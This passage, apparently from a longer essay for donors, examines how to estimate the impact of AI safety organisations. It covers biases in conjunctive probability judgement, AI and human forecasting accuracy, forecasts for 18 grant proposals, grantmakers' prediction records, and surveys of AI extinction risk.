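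Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) measured the size of this error in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*. Twenty-nine students watched a computer draw marbles from five boxes, then estimated the chance of drawing a particular kind of marble from one box, or particular kinds from two boxes at once. On average, their estimates were 3 or 4 percentage points too high for one box and 17 or 18 points too high for two. Watching more draws did not reduce this bias. Most of the students who answered consistently seemed to average the two chances, with about four-fifths of the weight on the lower one, instead of multiplying them. For chances of 50% and 80%, this gives 56% instead of 40%.

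In a second experiment, 20 of 41 students could see their own estimates for the single boxes while they judged the pairs. They overestimated the pairs by 8 points, compared with 20 points for the other students, although they still had to combine the numbers in their heads. Writing down the steps and multiplying with a calculator should remove the rest of this error, if the steps are sound.

The averaging habit would do the most damage when one of the steps is very unlikely. Combining 80% with 1% in this way gives about 17%, and combining it with 0.1% gives about 16%, when the correct answers are 0.8% and 0.08%. A donor who did this would barely notice that one group was ten times less likely to succeed than another. The experiment did not include chances this small, and people may treat them differently. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, tested one-off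 and repeated events, with and without causal links between them, and concluded that people use different strategies in different situations.

These findings are compatible with the multiple-stage fallacy, which makes results too low. The fallacy arises when somebody judges each stage separately and multiplies the probabilities, whereas these participants judged the combination directly. The same donor could make both errors, with a direct guess that is too high and a product that is too low.

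### Listing more routes

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) explains a related error. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against its alternative A is

s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s, the support, measures how strong the evidence for a description seems to the person judging it. Listing specific ways in which H could happen usually increases its support. Suppose a donor's support is 1 for "this group will make a difference" and 4 for "it won't", which gives the group a 20% chance. If a fundraising appeal lists five ways the group could help and this doubles the support for success, the chance rises to 2 / (2 + 4), or 33%. Listing ways to fail would have the opposite effect.

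Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues found this pattern among doctors (*Probability Judgment in Medicine*, 1995). They described a patient with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors estimated probabilities for two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other half saw three more diagnoses by name, and gave these three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. Here the longer list may have improved the doctors' judgement by reminding them of diseases they had overlooked.

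In another test, splitting a judgement clearly didn't make it more accurate. Fifty-two expert physicians in Tel Aviv each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes for a heart attack patient, from dying in hospital to surviving for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%, and each was higher than the rate in the medical literature. When 149 medical students considered only death or survival in hospital, the two averages added up to 99%. The physicians' overestimates therefore seem to arise because people neglect alternatives that nobody has spelled out.

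Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. A donor can do this by listing the ways a group could fail, duplicate other work or do harm as specifically as the ways it could succeed, and by making the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 100%. Describing two groups in equal detail also helps when comparing them, since otherwise the one with the longer list of possible benefits has an advantage. These experiments are about alternatives, any one of which is enough for the outcome to happen. They don't show what happens when somebody lists more steps that must all succeed, so they are not evidence for the multiple-stage fallacy.

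### Which error is likelier for an AI safety group

A typical chain for an AI safety group has around five broad steps, and its result is probably more often too high than too low. One reason is that each broad step contains several conditions, so people can overrate it just as they overrate a whole plan. In the first section's chain for group A, the chance that developers would adopt its method was 50%. Suppose adoption requires that developers find the method affordable (a 60% chance) and that it works on their newest models (a 50% chance if it is affordable). The correct figure is then 30%, but someone with the averaging habit would estimate 52%. Using 30% reduces group A's expected impact from 150 microdooms to 90.

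People's reluctance to write very small numbers, discussed earlier, also tends to inflate the estimate for the decisive step. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to overestimate very small values, such as one in 10 million, and underestimate very large ones. The person who builds the chain also often likes the group, or has just read the group's own account of how it could help, which may push the estimate higher.

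A sceptic who lists many narrow steps and gives each a cautious probability is more likely to make the opposite error, the multiple-stage fallacy. No experiment has compared the two errors for research groups, so the number of steps and the author's attitude are only clues to which error is more likely.

### Forecasts by language models

People can now ask an AI model to build the chain, and researchers have begun to test whether splitting helps models. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, generated 1,499 questions about events in late 2025. For some of these, they compared forecasts made with and without research on sub-questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and always answering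 50% scores 0.25. Splitting the questions improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132.

This gain of about 6% is statistically significant, but it may not come from the splitting. The models did extra research for the sub-questions two days later, so they had more and newer information.

Testing people would be harder. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post, notes that people have rarely tested multiplying probabilities to make yes-or-no forecasts. It suggests that four forecasters could make 70 forecasts in less than six hours, choosing at random whether to split each question. A test that small would reveal only a very large effect. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.2, detecting a gain of 0.009 at two standard errors would take roughly 4,000 forecasts with each method. Fewer would be enough if both methods were applied to the same questions.

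Choosing the steps is a separate problem. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict which factual questions their own forecasts would depend on. They then had the models forecast each event repeatedly and looked for the points on which the forecasts disagreed. The events were 59 college basketball games, with nine forecasts each, and 15 events on the forecasting site Metaculus, with about 30 each. The predicted questions matched the actual disagreements less often than a random reshuffling of the same questions did. Before one game, a model predicted that its forecasts would probably depend on free throws, but they differed over how many times one team had forced its opponents to lose the ball in an earlier game.

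For the Metaculus events, the models made their predictions without the web searches that informed their forecasts, which may explain some of the mismatch, but in the basketball test they had the same scouting reports throughout. A point on which forecasts disagree also doesn't necessarily decide the outcome. Still, a donor who asks a model for "the five key steps" and gets a plausible list shouldn't assume that the model's own estimate depends on them. Comparing several complete estimates is a better way to find out what the estimate depends on, and it might work with human advisers too.

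### From almanacs to research groups

The conditions that made splitting work in the almanac experiments are only partly present in AI safety. A group's chance of averting a catastrophe is extreme and uncertain, which favours splitting. But most of the successful examples replaced an unfamiliar number with parts that people knew something about, such as the population of the United States. Even then, the typical guess at the population was wrong by a factor of two in one of MacGregor and Armstrong's problems. An organisation's chain of conditional probabilities often replaces one unfamiliar number with five others. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, since someone who is too optimistic about a group's research may be too optimistic about its adoption too.

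These experiments also mostly measured how close people came to a single true value, whereas a donor has to rank groups. Nilsson and colleagues did check whether people put pairs of events in the right order of probability. Students who averaged ordered them about as well as students who multiplied, even though those who averaged gave estimates that were too high. If two groups' chances differ only moderately, comparing them directly may therefore rank them as well as multiplying the steps for each. Multiplying is more likely to improve the ranking when one group depends on a very unlikely step that a direct judgement would underweight.

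The evidence favours splitting off the steps that somebody knows something about and leaving the others whole. For group B's policy work, a donor can check the 60% chance that a regulator enforces the law against what happened to similar laws. Splitting the 1% chance that the law passes because of the group into five guesses would make the estimate look more careful but would probably make it less accurate, unless some of those guesses were easier than the original.

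## Whether the steps can be forecast and checked

Some steps in a chain happen or fail to happen within a few years, so a donor can check their estimates. For group B's policy work in the first section, anybody will be able to see whether a political opening comes, whether the law passes and whether a regulator enforces it. For group A's research, a donor can check whether developers adopt the method. Other steps may never have a known answer. Nobody can observe how much of the risk a law removed, or whether AI would have caused a catastrophe without it. Group B's third step, that the law passes *because of* the group, can only be partly checked, since the public can't see what caused the vote.

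### An AI system's forecasts for 18 proposals

The most direct attempt to forecast the checkable steps is the exercise on 18 open proposals mentioned in the first section. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, ran it in August 2026 and describes it in *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*. The company collected AI safety proposals that were still seeking money on 31 July, with goals from $50,000 to $2.9 million. Its AI system forecast one outcome for each proposal at three funding levels: none, part of the goal, and all of it. The system ran an average of 78 searches and read an average of 39 pages per proposal, and the 54 forecasts cost $57 in total.

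Every forecast answers a version of this question: by the end of 2028, will a named person or organisation outside the project take a publicly documented action that requires real commitment and relies on work the project produced after 1 August 2026? For the campaign group ControlAI, the action is a member of parliament signing one of its statements. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, it is a leading AI company or a government institute reporting that it used those tools in an official evaluation. Passing citations don't count. FutureSearch left out proposals that didn't suit the question, such as the debate show Doom Debates.

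A donor needs the difference between the forecasts with and without the gift, which can differ from the gap between funded and unfunded groups. Suppose half of all groups are strong and succeed 60% of the time, the other half are weak and succeed 20% of the time, and money changes neither figure. If donors fund 80% of the strong groups and 20% of the weak ones, 52% of the funded groups succeed, compared with 28% of the rest. This gap of 24 percentage points comes entirely from which groups the donors chose. FutureSearch therefore asked its system to forecast the effect of the gift itself. The forecast for a gift of $0 allows for other donors stepping in.

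The table lists nine of the 18 proposals, ordered by the gain from meeting each one's full funding goal. The last column divides that gain by the cost.

| Proposal | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Goal | Chance at $0 | Chance at full goal | Gain (points) | Gain per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians listed on its statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 31 | 3.1 |
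| Token taxes | An official document cites its policy memo | $370,000 | 41% | 62% | 21 | 5.7 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Two outside publications build on its research | $400,000 | 38% | 55% | 17 | 4.3 |
| GPAI Policy Lab | An outsider uses or cites its method for proving how a model was trained | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% | 16 | 0.6 |
| Understanding Trust | Two safety groups adopt its research | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 11 | 7.6 |
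| Transluce | Two companies or institutes report using its tools | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% | 10 | 0.5 |
| AI Safety Camp | Safety groups adopt two of its projects' results | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 | 20 |
| PauseAI US | Ten members of Congress sign its letter | $450,000 | 7% | 15% | 8 | 1.8 |
| Timaeus | Two outside groups use its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 3 | 0.5 |

FutureSearch ranked the proposals by total gain, which puts ControlAI first and AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers, near the bottom. Ranked by gain per dollar, the camp is first of the 18 proposals and ControlAI is sixth. ControlAI's first $250,000 is forecast to add 15 points, or 6 per $100,000, and the remaining $750,000 to add 16, or about 2 per $100,000. A donor with $250,000 would therefore get more per dollar from ControlAI than the table shows.

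### What a percentage point is worth

The outcomes differ in value, so the camp's lead doesn't make it the better choice. At the full funding goals, ControlAI does more good per dollar if 250 signatures are worth more than six and a half times as much as two adopted camp projects. For ControlAI's first $250,000, the threshold is 3.3 times. FutureSearch did not estimate these values and warned that its ranking does not imply worthiness. The camp can also use at most $50,000, so a large donor would have to look further down the list.

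The gain also depends on the number of signatures FutureSearch chose as the threshold. Its system estimated that ControlAI currently has 120 to 130 qualifying signatures and that $250,000 would add 25 to 45 more by the end of 2028. If the final number is roughly normally distributed, these figures and the three forecasts imply an average of about 224 signatures with no gift and 298 with $1 million, with a standard deviation of about 92. If FutureSearch had asked about 400 signatures instead of 250, the same money and extra signatures would have raised the probability by about 11 percentage points instead of 31. Differences between proposals in the table may therefore partly reflect the difficulty of their questions.

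FutureSearch published the system's written reasons for every proposal, and they show how much the strict wording matters. Many describe official bodies' reluctance to name the outside work they use. AI developers may already use Transluce's tools privately, which doesn't count. The AI Futures Project's best-known reports don't count either, because they came out before August. A group could do a lot of good and still fail its question, or pass it with work that doesn't affect the risk from AI.

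The system's research also found facts that a donor would want to know even without a chain of probabilities, such as Timaeus's merger into Resolution, a new and larger non-profit with its own funding. Timaeus gains only 3 points because of the merger, although its appeal was still online.

FutureSearch compared its forecasts for three proposals with those of Claude Code, a general-purpose AI agent. Without a gift, Claude gave ControlAI a 55% chance, against FutureSearch's 39%, because it took the group's own count of its supporters at face value. It gave the GPAI Policy Lab 28% instead of 11%, partly because it found that the lab's head sits on a scientific panel advising on the EU's AI law, a fact FutureSearch's system had missed. This 17-point gap is larger than the 16 points that $2.47 million is supposed to add. Some of the disagreement would cancel out if Claude also gave higher chances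 with the gift, but FutureSearch compared only the forecasts without it.

The company has an interest in showing that its product works, and it contacted none of the applicants. It cautions that the system does little research on warning signs that barely affect the outcome in question. A donor who feared that a project might speed up AI development would need to investigate that separately.

### How accurate AI forecasters are

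On questions that resolve within a few months, AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. Metaculus compared a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions that resolved between January and May 2026. A typical question was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. On a scale where 0 means the teams did equally well, the bots scored −1.25, up from −20 a year earlier. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the following season, a gap that chance could easily explain. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

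FutureSearch's record is good but short. Its bot answered only 51 of the 297 questions in the spring tournament for bots. Its average score would have put it in the top five, though Metaculus notes that it may have been lucky with so few questions. In September, its AI came fifth in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes the cup as the first that an AI has won, but adds that nobody has rigorously tested AI forecasts of events several years away.

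A different test gives a similar result. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The comparison uses human forecasts from 2024. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, and *The copier line*, a critique, points out that the systems could see the market price. Of 527 forecasters on the site, 442 did worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it. There is no market on whether anyone will adopt an AI Safety Camp project, so a system forecasting that has no market price to use.

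The donor's questions are also of a different kind from those in these tests. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists four kinds of forecast at which AI is still unproven: conditional, causal, about AI itself, and long-range. FutureSearch's exercise needs the first three, and its horizon of 29 months is several times longer than that of the tournaments. About a year before the post, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Both people and AI systems have also made poor forecasts about AI. In 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, which top forecasters had given only a 5% chance of happening that year when asked in the summer.

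Causal forecasts are especially hard to check, because each proposal will either get the gift or not, and nobody will see the other outcome. Researchers at the institute are trying to avoid this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game. They can load a saved game, change one thing, continue the game many times and compare the results with the AI's predictions. This is a sensible first test, but a system that predicts a game well may not predict how a gift affects a parliamentary campaign.

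The outcomes in 2028 won't show whether funding the 18 proposals has the forecast effect. If the forecasts are right, about 5.9 of the outcomes should happen with no gifts and 8.5 if one donor meets every funding goal, at a cost of $15.8 million. But either number would typically vary by about 2 by chance, even if the outcomes are independent. A funder could learn more by choosing at random among proposals it rates equally. If funding raises an outcome's probability by 14 percentage points on average, the funder would need about 90 funded and 90 unfunded proposals to detect the effect at two standard errors.

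### Grantmakers' own predictions

Grantmakers know much more about their grantees than an automated search finds, and two of them have checked their predictions. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes Open Philanthropy's record. Its staff can attach predictions to a grant when they recommend it, such as a 70% chance that a grantee will have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions across all the foundation's areas, not only AI safety, and had scored 743 as true or false.

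The average Brier score was 0.217, not much better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Most of the predictions were reasonably well calibrated. The exception was predictions of more than 90%, which came true only slightly more than half the time, though staff had scored just eight of these. The larger weakness was in telling successes from failures. The Brier score can be broken down as

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

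Uncertainty is 0.25 when half of the events happen. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and in this case is at most 0.25. Open Philanthropy's resolution was 0.037, which leaves a calibration error of only about 0.004. Sorting predictions into two equal groups, one where 69% came true and one where 31% did, would give the same resolution. That is useful, but it would not support fine distinctions between grants.

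Staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes, so more effort might improve them. The scores could also overstate accuracy, because the person who made a prediction usually judged whether it had come true. Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring. Surprisingly, longer-range forecasts were no less accurate. Prieto suspects that staff avoided long-range questions that seemed too hard to predict, so the result doesn't show that distant events are as easy to predict as near ones.

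GiveWell found a similar pattern in its global health grants. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 198 resolved forecasts out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. Events that GiveWell's researchers considered likely happened slightly less often than they expected, and unlikely events slightly more often. The researchers were also too optimistic about timing. In one case, they gave a 60% chance that a water programme would look at least six to eight times as cost-effective as cash transfers by April 2023. By then, they had too little new data to update their cost-effectiveness estimate. AI safety donors should expect similar delays, which matter more if dangerous AI may arrive soon.

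In both records, events given low probabilities happened more often than predicted. Open Philanthropy's lowest group of predictions averaged 6% and came true 12% of the time, and GiveWell's forecasts of 10% to 20% averaged 17% and came true 25% of the time. These were ordinary milestones, and many decisive steps are far less likely, so the results don't necessarily contradict the earlier argument that people put the probability of the decisive step in a chain too high. Group B's lead over group A disappears if its 1% chance of getting the law passed is really 0.5%. To distinguish 1% from 0.5% at two standard errors, a grantmaker would need to score about 1,600 predictions of around 1%, more than twice as many predictions as Open Philanthropy had scored in total.

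### Looking back at old grants

Even without forecasts, a donor can ask what became of earlier grants, but few AI safety funders publish this. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021) tried to evaluate, from public information, the first grantees of a fund that supports much AI safety work. The evaluator contacted hardly anyone, partly to see how far an outsider could get and partly to save money, and acknowledged that this clearly limited the work.

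*Review of past grants*, by another outsider, criticises the group that runs this fund for reporting its grants but rarely their results. One example is a $100,000 grant in July 2022 for a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. Nearly two years later, the reviewer could find no mention of the game online. Someone from the fund replied that speculative publicity grants like this had rarely succeeded. The fund had commissioned retrospective evaluations, but was unhappy with the results and looking for outside evaluators.

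A single failed grant is weak evidence about a fund that takes risks. To tell bad luck from bad judgement, a reader needs a list of all the grants with the expected chance of success for each. Success can also take a form that nobody forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes a team that had been developing statistical software for clinical trials. After GPT-4 came out, the team switched to AI safety and published research on attacks against AI models, and two of its members then worked on a paper at Anthropic. A forecast about the software would have missed this work, which fits Yudkowsky's remark about unforeseen routes.

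### Estimates of catastrophe

Donors estimating the probability that AI is dangerous can consult surveys, but they have no scores showing how accurate those forecasts are. The largest attempt to examine the disagreement was a tournament held from June to October 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts discussed risks to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid participants for being persuasive.

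Other surveys have given much higher figures, but they asked different people about different outcomes.

| Respondents | Year | Number | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 80 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | some of the 89 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | 1,321 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
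| People at a broad set of AI risk organisations | 2021 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% |
| People at leading AI safety groups and AI companies | 2021 | 44 | The future is drastically worse because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | 30% |
| Leaders at a summit on existential risk | 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |

Individual answers varied even more than the averages. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of tournament participants' answers on extinction by AI ran from about one in a million to 37%. The AI researchers' mean answer was 16.2%, three times their median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of a talk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a very similar question before the event. People who choose to attend such an event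 are probably more worried than most researchers.

Selection also affects surveys of experts. About 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken AI risk seriously. Half of the experts dropped out before the end, and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. The two surveys from 2021 show the same problem on a smaller scale. The survey with a median of 30% covered a narrower range of risks than the survey with a median of 10%, so its estimates should have been lower. But at least 5 of its 44 respondents worked at MIRI, and the median among the MIRI respondents was 70%.

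Estimates can depend more on how the question is asked than on who answers it. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when asked for percentages. A member of the institute's staff thought this would affect experts and superforecasters less, since they think about probabilities more often, but no one had tested this. A commenter replied that even a much smaller effect would drastically change the estimates.

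Asking AI models doesn't provide an independent check, because they are trained largely on human writing. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI researchers' question, and the models' answers fall within the human range, as one would expect.

### How much research could prevent

The 2021 survey of 44 people is unusual because its first question combines two steps in a research group's chain. Respondents estimated the chance that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity doesn't do enough *technical* safety research. That outcome requires both that AI is dangerous and that more research would have prevented the harm. The median answer was 20%, and answers ranged from 1.9% to 98%. One respondent, who answered 68%, said a few more hours of thought or a change of mood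 could easily move the figure by tens of percentage points.

Dividing a person's answer to this question by their answer about AI that doesn't do what its deployers intended gives an estimate of the share of that danger they think research could remove. Several people gave the same figure for both, which suggests they think enough research would remove nearly all of it. Others answered 5% and 30%, or 20% and 90%, which suggests about a fifth. One of them explained that research was necessary but far from sufficient. The ratio is only a rough guide, because a few respondents gave a higher figure for the first question, and one of these was counting research that would prevent other kinds of catastrophe.

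Disagreement over the share of the danger that research could remove matters more for choosing between organisations than disagreement over the total risk. The total risk is a factor in both groups' chains, so it cancels when they are compared, while the share that research could remove appears only in group A's. Two donors who both put the danger at 30% could therefore differ by a factor of five on group A and agree about group B.

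### Why good forecasters can't settle it

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions and their views on long-term risks, so accuracy has so far given little help in choosing between estimates of catastrophe. The analysis used the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate, and both had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI did reach that level. This is a reason to doubt superforecasters' views on AI timing, but fast progress doesn't by itself show that AI will kill everyone.

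Older forecasts offer little help. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found that many were too vague to score.

Even waiting until 2100 would do little to show which forecast of extinction by AI was better, because nobody would be left to observe extinction and survival is likely under all the forecasts. Suppose an observer trusts two forecasters equally, and one puts the chance of extinction at 0.38% and the other at 3%. They therefore give survival a 99.6% and a 97% chance. If humanity is still here in 2100, Bayes' theorem implies that the observer should favour the first forecaster by only 51% to 49%. If the second forecaster had said 25%, the split would be 57% to 43%.

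Donors can still check where an estimate of catastrophe came from, as the correction of Hassan's misattributed 0.75% showed, and whether it fits their other beliefs. They can also ask about nearer events that would make the distant ones more or less likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asks a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity, smaller disasters caused by AI, and the chance that a major government restricts the release of an AI model. The question about government restrictions is directly relevant to whether a policy group will get its political opening, and people will be able to see whether such a restriction happened.
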